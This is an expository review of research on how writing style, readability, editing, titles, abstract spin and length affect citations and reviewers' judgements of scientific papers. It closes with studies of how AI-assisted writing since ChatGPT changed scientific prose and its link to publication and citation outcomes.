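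Function words also carry some content. For example, people who ran an experiment write that something "was" the case, while theorists write that it "is". Articles with more past-tense auxiliary verbs were cited less, but this may reflect the kind of research rather than the choice of tense. Boghrati and colleagues controlled for whether an article was theoretical, using a classifier that was right about 91 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that they had no measure of how good or new the ideas were.

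Papers with more first-person pronouns in their opening sections tended to have more citations, but those with more in the methods and results tended to have fewer. Papers with simpler openings, which used fewer articles ("a", "an" and "the") and prepositions, also tended to have more citations. Similarly, the Center for Global Development's *Write Your Economics Papers More Clearly. It Pays Off in Influence* (2019) reports that papers in the *American Economic Review* with the least readable introductions had fewer citations.

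The function words in abstracts, by contrast, added almost nothing to the prediction. This counts somewhat against the idea that style works mainly by attracting readers, since many people see only the abstract when they decide whether to read on. Boghrati and colleagues also ran small experiments with online participants, who were not researchers deciding what to cite. These participants rated research as more important when a single sentence used "we" or the present tense.

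Veresoglou and Agathokleous (2026) got an equally small estimate from a similar analysis of ecology reviews. *On the makeup of high-impact reviews in ecology* studied 333 reviews published in ten journals in 2020, comparing reviews within each journal. Two measures of style together explained 0.9 per cent of the variation in citations, and the number of words explained another 1.0 per cent. Even these figures are doubtful, because chance alone often produces correlations this small among 333 papers, yet the paper reports p-values of 0.01 to 0.02 for style.

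One of the two measures was "clout", a software score for how confident and authoritative a text sounds. Reviews with more clout had fewer citations, whereas Boghrati and colleagues, using the same family of software, found that social science articles with more clout had more citations. Confident wording may suit some fields better than others, or one of the results may be due to chance.

Veresoglou and Agathokleous also divided each review into five parts to test the shape of its story. They expected highly cited reviews to set the scene at the beginning and return to it at the end. This pattern was more common in the most cited quarter than in the least cited, but the difference was significant only when they excluded one journal with very short reviews. Words such as "think" and "believe" also became less frequent over the course of the review more often in highly cited reviews, but that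 difference was significant only when they included the journal.

### Language that outsiders can understand

Clear writing could gain citations by letting people in other fields understand and use a result. Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, a paper for a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, built a model of this process. The share of people in a field who adopt an idea equals how well that field understands it:

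comprehension = ζ − λ × k^ψ × i ÷ a^φ − η × k × a

Here i is the field's distance from the idea's origin, on a scale from 0 to 1, k is the depth of knowledge behind the idea, and a is how accessible the language is. The other symbols are positive constants. More accessible language shrinks the second term, which helps distant fields most. Berkes and Gaetani call this effect bridging. More accessible language also increases the third term, because simpler wording loses precision that every reader needs. They call this effect dilution.

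Suppose comprehension is 1 − 0.2 × i ÷ a − 0.2 × a. The table compares technical language (a = 0.5) with plain language (a = 1).

| Language | Own field | Halfway | Most distant field | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Plain | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

In this example, plain language changes who adopts the idea but not how many people do. An author who cares most about recognition from close colleagues will choose the technical version. Authors will choose even more technical language for deeper ideas if the harm from lost precision grows faster with depth than the benefit of reaching outsiders.

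Berkes and Gaetani tested the model on biomedical concepts that first appeared in abstracts between 1980 and 2009, such as "leptin" and "exome sequencing". They measured the accessibility of the abstracts that introduced each concept by the share of their words that appeared in at least 0.1 per cent of other abstracts that year. Unlike a syllable count, this measure treats short technical words as hard. To measure how widely a concept spread, they used a language model to compare the meaning of the abstracts that introduced it with that of the abstracts that used it over the next ten years.

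Concepts introduced in more accessible language spread more widely. Among concepts from the same subject area and year, those introduced in language one standard deviation more accessible had, on average, about 0.12 standard deviations more breadth of adoption. Over the period, the share of common words fell by about 4 percentage points, and breadth of adoption fell by about half a standard deviation.

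Berkes and Gaetani also compared how different fields took up the same concept, so differences in the concept's overall quality can't explain the results. When the share of words familiar to a field was one standard deviation higher, the field was more than 5 percentage points more likely to adopt the concept. But familiar words also indicate relevance. Cardiologists know many of the words in an abstract about heart valves, and they would be more likely than other researchers to use its ideas even if it were badly written. The controls for subject area are too broad to remove all of the effect of relevance.

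Neither comparison shows that accessible language increases total use. The first compares concepts with similar numbers of adopting papers, and the second compares fields for a single concept. This may explain an apparent conflict with Weinberger and colleagues, who found that abstracts with fewer easy words were cited more. Technical words could bring more citations from within a field but fewer from distant ones. The link between readability and citations could then vary by field, depending on how many citations come from outside it.

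Berkes and Gaetani asked ChatGPT to rewrite a 1996 abstract on immunity in fruit flies in more accessible language, which raised the share of common words from 77.9 to 92.7 per cent. If the link between common words and how broadly a concept spreads were entirely causal, a change that large would increase the breadth by about 0.2 standard deviations. With its original abstract, the paper received more than 6,000 citations and was part of the research behind a Nobel Prize.

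Kelsey Hannah, a PhD candidate, compared citations to 500 conservation papers in English and 16 other languages (University of Queensland, 2025). The median was 37 citations for the English papers and zero for the others. Papers in other languages probably also appear in less prominent journals and more often concern local species. However, English-language papers cited those with an English abstract more often, which suggests that part of the gap exists because many researchers can't read the papers.

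### When clarity makes a result more useful

A paper that is translated or rewritten without jargon may get its extra citations because it has become more useful, even though only its presentation has changed. A translation can, for example, let a doctor in Brazil use a Japanese study. In a smaller example from Connell, quoted by Bas, writing that exposure brought "a greater risk of death" is more informative than writing that the risk "was different".

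Unlike clear wording, promotional words such as "unprecedented" don't help anyone apply a result. Citation counts don't distinguish between these two kinds of wording, but examining the citing papers sometimes can. If clearer wording makes a method easier to use, more papers should apply the method as well as mention it in their introductions. Berkes and Gaetani come closer to measuring this than most citation studies do, because they count a paper as an adopter only if the concept appears in its abstract.

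Their model assumes that potential users are spread evenly across fields and that each adoption is equally valuable to society. Under these assumptions, an author rewarded equally for every adoption would choose the level of accessibility that is best for society. But if most potential citers work in the author's own field, a reward for citations would favour technical language, even where plainer wording would help more people outside it.

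In the model, simpler language can make an idea harder to apply, but it never misleads anyone into using the idea. The model leaves out an easier way to reach outsiders, which is to drop qualifications. Deleting "in mice" from "the drug shrank tumours in mice" shortens the sentence and makes the result seem relevant to more readers. Some of them may cite the paper for an effect in people that nobody has tested.

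## Randomised experiments on readers and reviewers

Almost every study described so far compares different papers, so the better-written ones may also report better research. An experiment avoids this problem by making two versions of the same paper and randomly assigning readers to one of them. The substance is the same in both versions, and the two groups of readers are alike on average. If their ratings differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the text without having to measure the quality of the research.

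An invented example with two papers and two economists shows how the comparison works:

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Economist 1 | original: 8 | edited: 6 |
| Economist 2 | edited: 7 | original: 4 |

Economist 2 is stricter, and rated the edited version of paper A and the original version of paper B. Editing therefore seems to lower A's rating by 1 point and raise B's by 2. Averaging the two changes cancels out the difference in strictness and gives a gain of 0.5 points.

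### Professional editing of economics papers

In *Writing matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2024) used this design with 30 papers by 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, who received free editing in return. The students had worked on each paper for about eight months on average, and no journal had accepted any of the papers. Only four students were native English speakers.

Two professional editors spent a total of six hours on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. One improved the structure and the other polished the sentences. The student then checked that the meaning had not changed.

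The working-paper version, *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), gives examples from the editors' guideline, which recommends "use" over "utilize" and "we investigated it" over "we conducted an investigation on it". Editors should cut either "first" or "novel" from "We are the first to introduce a novel method", so the editing didn't work by adding praise. The guideline also advises removing hedges such as "I would argue", which could make claims sound more certain, but it allows qualifications that prevent misunderstanding.

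Thirty economists in Australia each rated ten papers, five original and five edited, and never saw both versions of the same paper. All of them had refereed for journals, and four were journal editors. None knew that some papers had been edited, and only six guessed that the study was about writing. They spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper. Eighteen professional writers and editors rated the writing separately.

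These writing experts rated the edited versions 0.60 standard deviations better written, or 1.22 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They also rated them easier to read (by 0.53 standard deviations) and more concise (0.50), with fewer mistakes (0.67) and a key message easier to find (0.58). The Flesch–Kincaid grade of the introductions fell only from 15.3 to 14.7, so the formula reflected little of the improvement that readers easily noticed.

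The table shows how editing changed the economists' judgements. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Economists' judgement | Effect of editing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the paper | 0.20 standard deviations higher | 0.01 to 0.40 |
| Chance they would accept it for a general conference (59% for originals) | 8.4 points higher | 3 to 14 |
| Chance they would reject it as a journal editor without review (48%) | 5.1 points lower | 12 lower to 2 higher |
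| Chance of publication in a good journal (33%) | 4.1 points higher | 0 to 8 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.20 standard deviations higher | 0.02 lower to 0.41 higher |

The gain of 8.4 points is large for six hours of work. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite a study of the *Journal of Human Resources* in which being a former colleague of an editor raised an author's chance of getting a paper past the editors by 3.7 points. But that study used real decisions, whereas the economists in the experiment only stated how likely they would be to accept a paper, and they could accept as many as they liked.

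The conference result is the strongest in the table, but it was not one of the experiment's main outcomes. *Paper quality* (Feld, 2020), the study's public plan, lists those as the economists' ratings of writing and of overall quality. The effect on overall quality was only just significant, and the effect on writing fell just short of significance. A joint test of the four measures other than writing gave a p-value of 0.0125, so editing probably improved the economists' opinion of the papers, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

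The experiment also doesn't show why opinions improved. Economists may have understood the edited papers better and seen strengths they would have missed in the originals, in which case their higher ratings were more accurate. Or they may have taken fluent prose as a sign of careful research. Testing their comprehension would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Editing seemed to help badly written papers more. Feld and colleagues split the papers into two halves by the writing experts' ratings of the originals:

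| Effect of editing | Worse-written half | Better-written half | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, rated by writing experts | 1.04 SD | 0.17 SD | 0.0002 |
| Writing quality, rated by economists | 0.40 SD | −0.01 SD | 0.06 |
| Overall quality, rated by economists | 0.29 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.41 |
| Chance of conference acceptance | 11.1 points | 5.8 points | 0.35 |
| Chance of publication in a good journal | 5.1 points | 3.0 points | 0.63 |

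The gap in the first row is probably exaggerated. Only three experts rated each original, and their ratings were used both to sort the papers into halves and as the baseline for measuring improvement. An original that got unusually low ratings by chance was more likely to land in the worse-written half, and its edited version would then seem to have improved even if the editing did nothing. The economists' ratings weren't used to sort the papers, so they don't have this problem. Their judgements of the research improved more for the worse-written half, but the differences between the halves could easily be due to chance.

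Two of the three researchers had a commercial interest in the result. Corinna Lines and Libby Ross worked for Write Limited, the consultancy that did the editing, and both edited papers for the experiment. The consultancy received NZ$7,500 from Feld's research grant, or NZ$250 per paper. Feld also occasionally works as a freelance language editor. The raters didn't know which papers were edited, and the plan and data are public, which reduces the risk of bias.

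An earlier experiment found the opposite. In 1980 Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts rated the clearer versions less favourably. Feld and colleagues give more weight to their own result because they used more papers, professional editors and whole papers instead of a single section. They also mention a 2021 experiment by Freeling and colleagues, in which undergraduates understood abstracts better, and were more confident in their understanding, when the researchers had improved the writing.

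### Clear and unclear articles in marketing

The survey of marketing professors mentioned earlier was also an experiment, but a weaker one. In *Marketing Ideas*, Warren, Farmer and colleagues (2021) scored published articles on four features: concrete words, examples, common words and active voice. They chose three articles with high scores, three with average scores and three with low scores. Each professor read roughly the first page of one of these articles, chosen at random.

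| Professors' responses | Clear | Average | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text they said they understood | 82.0% | 73.7% | 68.5% |
| Impression of the article (1 to 7) | 4.11 | 3.21 | 3.51 |
| Impression of the authors (1 to 7) | 5.47 | 5.43 | 4.93 |

Clarity affected professors' understanding about as much as expertise did. Professors said they understood 82.4 per cent of an article from their own research area and 71.2 per cent of one from another area. The Flesch and Fog readability scores did not predict how much they understood.

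However, the professors read different articles, not different versions of one article, so the clear ones may simply have had easier or more interesting content. To check for this, Warren and colleagues asked 107 other professors to rate the research quality from the titles, authors and abstracts. These professors rated the clear articles 4.58, the average ones 4.22 and the unclear ones 4.40. The differences were not significant, but they follow the same order as the impressions in the table, so differences in the research could explain some of the results.

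With only three articles at each level, one unusual article could also change an average considerably. Adding more professors would not solve this, because they would still read the same nine articles.

In another experiment, Warren and colleagues asked marketing PhD students to summarise their own research and a colleague's. The 47 students who finished rated the summary of their own work as clearer (5.47 against 4.93 out of 7). Two readers who didn't know which summary was which rated the students' summaries of their own work as slightly less clear (4.24 against 4.51), although that difference was not significant. Authors may therefore miss problems that an outside editor would notice.

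Warren and colleagues counted citations only in their separate analysis of 1,640 articles. Based on its coefficients, an article one standard deviation clearer on all four features had about 50 per cent more citations on Google Scholar. Like other corpus studies, that analysis can't show that clarity caused the difference.

### Titles that state the result

*Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?* (Wager, Altman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a title such as "Drug X reduces pain" makes readers more confident that the drug works. The study used an invented drug, Anticox, and an invented disease, Green's syndrome. The 144 participants were doctors and senior medical or dental students attending lectures in the UK and Croatia.

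All participants first read the same abstract, which described ten patients who took the drug, with no comparison group. They then read an abstract of a randomised trial with 48 patients. Its title began "Anticox reduces pain in Green's syndrome" for about half of the participants and "Anticox versus placebo in Green's syndrome" for the rest. After each abstract, participants marked a 100-millimetre line to show how strongly they agreed that the drug was effective.

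Stating the result in the title made no clear difference to agreement. Average agreement after the second abstract was 73.2 millimetres with the title that stated the result and 74.2 with the other. Adjusted for participants' answers to the first abstract, agreement was 2.4 millimetres lower with the result in the title (95 per cent interval from 8.5 lower to 3.6 higher). Such a title is therefore unlikely to increase confidence by much, at least for readers like these.

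Wager and colleagues point out that people at a lecture on evaluating evidence may be unusually careful, and that some may have skipped the title. Everyone also had the abstract, so the title added little information. The experiment did not test whether such a title makes people more likely to open a paper, which is the most plausible way it would increase citations.

### Abstracts that overstate the results

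Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. For example, a trial might find that a drug does not lengthen patients' lives, while the abstract concludes that the drug "showed promising activity" in one subgroup. This report treats such a conclusion as part of a paper's presentation because the data do not support it.

Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, took published abstracts of cancer trials that had spin in their conclusions and no significant effect on the main outcome. They rewrote each abstract without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians with research experience to read one abstract, either in its original version or in the rewritten one. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10:

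| Clinicians' rating | With spin | Without spin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the treatment | 3.6 | 2.9 | significant |
| Interest in reading the full article | 5.1 | 4.3 | significant |
| Rigour of the methods | 4.5 | 5.1 | significant |
| Importance of the study | 4.6 | 4.9 | not significant |
| Interest in another trial | 4.8 | 4.2 | not significant |

Spin raised clinicians' ratings of benefit and interest by about a quarter of a standard deviation, judging by the published confidence intervals, but they also thought the trials were less rigorous. An overstated abstract might therefore attract more readers and then lose some of their trust. This fits the corpus finding that promotional language is associated with a larger increase in views than in citations.

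Spin may have had this effect partly because of what the abstracts left out. Some forms of spin omit the main outcome or report it incompletely, so readers can't correct the conclusion. In a later experiment, *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, 622 primary care physicians in Japan read abstracts with or without overstated conclusions. The abstracts reported the main outcomes clearly, and the overstatement had no significant effect on how the physicians rated the treatment. Those who read the overstated versions also rated the conclusions' validity 0.97 points lower. The two experiments used different abstracts and different kinds of doctors, but together they suggest that overstatement influences readers most when they can't check it.

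Being open about weaknesses may do authors little harm. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* reports an experiment in which 300 authors of clinical trial reports each read the abstract of a systematic review (a study that gathers and assesses the research on one question), with or without a section on the limitations of the evidence. Average confidence in the results differed between the two groups by only 0.19 points out of 10, and the confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about 0.7 in either direction.

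### Shorter and plainer summaries

Papers with longer abstracts tend to have more citations, but corpus studies can't show whether the length itself helps. Jasmin Helbach and colleagues ran a trial of abstract length, registered as the University of Oldenburg's *Readers' Attention of Shorter Versus Longer Abstracts of Systematic Reviews*. They randomly assigned 1,941 researchers who had recently published a systematic review to an abstract of either 277 or 771 words. Both abstracts described the same review, published in two places, of two kinds of kidney stone surgery. The trial compared how much attention readers gave each abstract and how informative, accurate, attractive and concise they found it.

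The design holds the research constant, but with a single pair of abstracts it cannot fully separate the effect of length from other differences in the writing. It also can't test whether longer abstracts gain citations by matching more searches, because every participant received the abstract through a link. Helbach (2025), in *Reporting von systematischen Reviews*, a dissertation based on several studies, concludes that 250 to 300 words seem to be enough for an informative abstract of a systematic review. That is longer than the average abstract in many fields.

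Plainer wording does not always improve understanding. In *Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings*, 813 midwifery students in the UK and Ireland read either the abstracts or the plain-language summaries of two systematic reviews. For the review with a clear result, 64.2 per cent of plain-summary readers identified the main finding, compared with 59.6 per cent of abstract readers. For the review with an uncertain result, the figures were 39.3 and 42.7 per cent. Neither difference was significant. The uncertainty of the result seems to have affected understanding more than the wording did.

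### From ratings to citations

None of these experiments counted citations. Participants judged a text within minutes of receiving it, but a paper collects citations over years, from people who find it, read it and later need it for their own work. Editing that makes a good first impression may not matter to a researcher who spends a week applying the paper's method. On the other hand, a better title or abstract might attract more readers, and the experiments couldn't detect this because every participant had already agreed to read the text.

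The economics experiment is most informative about decisions that people make quickly. Feld and colleagues note that conference committees may read only an abstract or introduction, and that some journal editors reject papers after a brief look. Editing that helps a paper through these stages could increase its citations by getting it into a better journal.

A trial that counts citations would need a different design. A paper usually has only one published version, so researchers can't compare the citations of its edited and original versions as they can compare ratings. They would have to edit a random half of a large set of manuscripts and compare the two halves. The number of papers needed in each half is roughly:

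n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ² is the variance of log citations and δ is the difference in log citations that the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 sets the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With a variance of 1.3, as in the earlier tables, detecting a 10 per cent increase in citations would take about 4,500 papers, half of them in each group. Detecting a 20 per cent increase would take about 1,200.

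At NZ$250 per paper, editing 2,250 papers would cost about NZ$560,000 and take 13,500 hours. The trial could be smaller if it adjusted for things known before the editing, such as the field and the authors' earlier citations. If these explained a third of the variation, about 3,000 papers in total would be enough.

Manuscripts should be edited before they are submitted to a journal, so that any citations gained through the journal count as part of the effect. The researchers would have to follow every manuscript, including those that no journal accepted. Dropping the rejected ones would bring back collider bias, since editing may help weaker papers get published. Independent experts would also need to check that the editing had not changed the substance.

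A second trial could randomise papers after acceptance, when editing can no longer affect which journal publishes them, and so measure the effect on readers alone. Titles would be the cheapest thing to test, because the trial would need almost no money for editors. Authors could write two acceptable titles for each accepted paper, and the journal could choose one at random. This would provide the variation in titles, independent of content, that Bramoullé and Ductor said was necessary. The trial would still need as many papers as a trial of full editing to detect the same difference, and at least three years after publication for citations to accumulate.

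## What happened when AI made polished prose cheap

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can turn rough notes into fluent academic English with little effort from the user. The release was an unplanned test of one explanation for the links between style and success, that good writing is a sign of good research. If that explanation is right, the links should weaken once weak papers can be as fluent as strong ones. The test was not randomized, because authors chose whether to use AI.

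### Why a costly trait can indicate quality

The economist Michael Spence made the underlying argument in 1973, using education as the example. A trait can indicate ability without improving it, as long as less able people find the trait harder to acquire.

Suppose that being taken for a careful researcher is worth 12 hours of work to an author, and that each unit of polish takes a careful author 2 hours and a careless one 4. Three units would take the careful author 6 hours, which is worthwhile, but would take the careless author 12, which leaves no gain. Reviewers can then treat three units of polish as a sign of care.

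Now suppose AI cuts the time needed for a unit of polish to 1.5 hours for the careful author and 2 for the careless one. The careless author will fake anything below six units, so the careful author has to produce six to stand out. That takes 9 hours instead of 6, even though each unit takes less time. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, derives the same result in a formal model, where AI assistance can leave people worse off overall even if their work still reveals their ability. But prose can only become so polished. If the limit is five units, careless authors can match the best writing in 10 hours, and polish no longer distinguishes the two groups.

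Employers gave tailored job applications less weight once AI could write them. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models arrived, tailoring did much less to raise the chance of being hired, and it no longer predicted completion. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent after a platform introduced an AI tool for cover letters. Employers turned to work histories instead.

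Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that polished manuscripts served academics in the same way, as proof of months of work. The comparison isn't exact, because reviewers can read the research itself, and clear writing helps them understand it. Good prose could therefore keep some of its value after it stops being a sign of care.

### How scientific prose changed

AI assistance spread quickly. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tracked 379 words that language models favour in 1.2 million biomedical papers. If a share q of papers contains a word, and the trend from before ChatGPT predicts a share p, then:

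share of papers with AI assistance ≥ (q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33 per cent, so AI had helped with at least 0.17 ÷ 0.67 = 25 per cent of them. This is a minimum because it assumes that every assisted abstract contains the word. Using many words at once raised the estimate to 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers. The estimates include light editing and assume that, without AI, vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend. In astronomy, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates the share at 54 per cent for 2025, give or take 8 points.

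In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that words became longer and sentences simpler in 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024, with a sharp turn in 2024 in every broad field. To check whether AI could be the cause, they had four language models polish 1,000 abstracts written in 2020 by authors in China. All four made the same kind of change, with denser vocabulary and fewer subordinate clauses.

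Longer words have lowered Flesch readability scores more than simpler sentences have raised them. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, report that the average Flesch Reading Ease of arXiv abstracts fell by 5.6 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Connecting words such as "for" and "and" also became less common.

The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, saw a much larger fall in the readability of submissions. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report that readability was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021, and that heavily AI-written submissions account for nearly all of the decline. The abstracts of these submissions contained more jargon and more nouns such as "operationalization", but fewer passive verbs and hedges.

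AI polish in this period was therefore close to the opposite of the professional editing in Feld and colleagues' experiment, which favoured plain words.

### The reversal

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether complex writing was still associated with success. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law). They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies before and after. They used the differences to identify later abstracts that AI had probably helped write.

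Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of more than 260,000 manuscripts written since 2023 using the Flesch score, with its sign reversed so that a higher number means harder text. They measured quality by whether the preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex abstracts were associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints written without AI assistance, but a lower chance among those written with it. This reversal appeared on all three servers, and it held when Kusumegi and colleagues controlled for field and month. They found the same pattern when they measured complexity by syllables per word or by clauses built on present participles ("highlighting the need for…"). Promotional language also showed this reversal.

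Publication is a rough outcome measure for recent papers, since a preprint posted in May 2024 had only a month to reach a journal. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the test on all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference, using reviewers' scores. Complex writing was again associated with higher scores in unassisted papers and lower scores in AI-assisted ones. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) also reports that rejected ICLR papers tended to contain more AI-modified text.

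The detection method misses authors who thoroughly rewrote the AI's output, and it covers only abstracts. When Gartenberg and colleagues checked full manuscripts, they found considerable AI text in the bodies of some papers whose abstracts showed little. The "unassisted" group therefore probably includes many assisted papers. The data also end in mid-2024, and newer models may write differently.

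A more serious problem is that AI editing itself makes text more complex, so an assisted paper's complexity score partly reflects how much the AI wrote. Suppose authors with strong results use AI to fix a few sentences, while authors with weak results have it write the whole abstract. The weak papers will then have the most complex abstracts and the most rejections, even if no reviewer cares about style.

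The result for unassisted papers doesn't show that complexity helps, either. Complexity more likely went with some other strength of the paper, such as having more results to report. Kusumegi and colleagues cite the experiment by Feld and colleagues as earlier evidence that complex writing goes with merit, but economists in that experiment gave higher ratings to versions that were slightly easier to read.

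### Discounted polish or weaker papers

If readers simply stopped treating polish as a good sign, the link between polish and publication would fall to zero. It would become negative only if reviewers penalised AI-style prose or weaker papers contained more of it.

The *Organization Science* data help separate these two explanations because they include rejected manuscripts and the editors' decisions. Gartenberg and colleagues used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to score each abstract from 0 (human) to 100 per cent (AI). The table covers first submissions after ChatGPT's release.

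| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Readability (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 0.04 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

Light use of AI did no visible harm, but heavy use was associated with many more rejections, and poor readability doesn't explain them. Papers with fully AI-written abstracts were 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected without review than papers with fully human-written ones, after controlling for readability, date, editor and whether the whole team worked in countries where English is not the native language.

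But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer had a significant effect on decisions, while better-written papers still did better. This suggests that people who rely heavily on AI tend to submit papers that editors would reject anyway. If editors disliked AI prose itself, an author's heavily assisted papers should have done worse than their other papers. The result is not conclusive, because the comparison depends on authors who submitted several papers with different amounts of AI text, and it could miss a modest penalty.

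The growth in the number of papers also suggests weaker work. Submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and the increase consisted of mostly AI-assisted papers. If AI makes it worthwhile to write up results that authors would once have left unwritten, the average assisted paper will be weaker even if nobody's best work has changed.

So the reversal probably reflects mostly a change in which papers have polished prose, not a new dislike of polish among reviewers. Readers may still learn to give less weight to polished prose. Cui and colleagues report that tailored cover letters on the labour platform lost more value among experienced employers.

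Whether reviewers should discount polish is a separate matter, which Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, examine with a formal model. An author divides effort between substance, x, and presentation, y, and the chance that a journal endorses the paper is:

e × (π₀ + s_x × x + s_y × y)

Here e is how intensively the journal assesses papers, π₀ is a constant, and s_x and s_y are the weights reviewers give to substance and presentation. Compared with a platform that only checks papers for errors, the journal encourages more substantive work only if s_y is small enough relative to s_x. If competition for research resources stays the same, this limit on s_y relative to s_x falls as presentation takes less effort. Reviewers who slightly favour well-presented papers can therefore start to discourage research without changing their habits, because authors now gain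 more from each hour they spend on wording.

In the model, a journal's commitment to ignore presentation becomes more valuable as papers become easier to polish, although the journal then chooses papers less accurately. Kostakos recommends that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. A strict version of that rule would also remove the reward for writing clearly enough for other researchers to use a result.

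### Did non-native English speakers gain?

AI has made the English of non-native speakers more like that of native speakers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 AI helped with 72 per cent of biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and 37 per cent of those from other countries. Words that AI favours, many of them uncommon in ordinary English, were much rarer in the first group's papers before 2023 but about equally common in both groups' by 2025.

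Non-native speakers also seem to have written more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that on bioRxiv, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 89 per cent more preprints after they began using AI, relative to similar authors who didn't. The increase was 40 per cent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. These figures may be too high, because someone about to post many preprints has more chances to be detected as an AI user. Lin and colleagues similarly found that non-native authors whose vocabulary became more complex increased their output relative to native speakers.

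There is less evidence that individual papers did better. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in countries where English is not the native language had a rate of rejection without review that was 32 points higher, and using AI did not narrow the gap. Among papers that reached reviewers, those with heavier AI use were rejected more often, except when they came from these teams. The main gain so far may therefore be more papers, which could raise an author's total citations without raising the citations of any one paper.

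### Citations of AI-assisted papers

There is less evidence on citations themselves than on publication decisions, which are only one step towards them. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Web of Science for eight words favoured by AI, such as "pivotal", "crucial" and "additionally". Gray compared articles that contain at least two of these words with all articles from the same field and year. The table shows their citations relative to the average, which is 1, and the share that ranked among the most cited tenth.

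| Articles with the marker words | 2016–2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations relative to average | 1.10–1.24 | 1.04 |
| Share in the most cited tenth | 13.6–14.4% | 11.2% |

Before ChatGPT, articles with these words had more citations than average, as did articles with promotional language. Their advantage shrank in 2023. The fall was small, but AI-assisted articles could have been cited much less than the others, whose citations would have kept the average up. If a third of the 2023 articles contained the words only because of AI, and the others kept an average of 1.17, the AI-assisted third would have averaged about 0.78. But Gray warns that assisted papers were probably more common late in the year, so they had less time to collect citations. That could explain some or all of the fall.

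In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics papers, using a language model trained on original and AI-rewritten abstracts to identify AI-assisted papers. The assisted papers had fewer citations in total. To account for timing, the researchers also counted citations within fixed periods after publication, and found no consistent difference between assisted and unassisted papers from the same era.

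This makes a large citation gain or loss from AI assistance unlikely in health informatics, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Feng and colleagues set their detector to avoid false alarms, so it must have missed many assisted papers. If 30 per cent of the "unassisted" group had used AI, a true difference of 10 per cent would appear as only 7 per cent. The assisted papers also appeared in journals with higher average impact factors, which should have raised their citation counts, so they may have had slightly fewer citations than unassisted papers in similar journals.

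AI assistance also goes with a different pattern of citations. Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, studied about two million biomedical and life science papers from 2021 to 2024 using the disruption index:

(N_i − N_j) ÷ (N_i + N_j)

N_i is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, and N_j is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references. If ten later papers cite a paper and eight of them cite none of its references, the index is (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. Among papers by the same author in the same field, those with more AI-like text tended to have a lower index in 2021 but a higher one in 2023 and 2024.

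The index doesn't measure how many citations a paper gets, since counts of 80 and 20 give the same value as counts of 8 and 2. The change may also come from the reference lists. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI began to cite newer and slightly less-cited work. Later papers that cite an assisted paper are less likely to also cite those references, so the index would rise even if the assisted papers were no more original.

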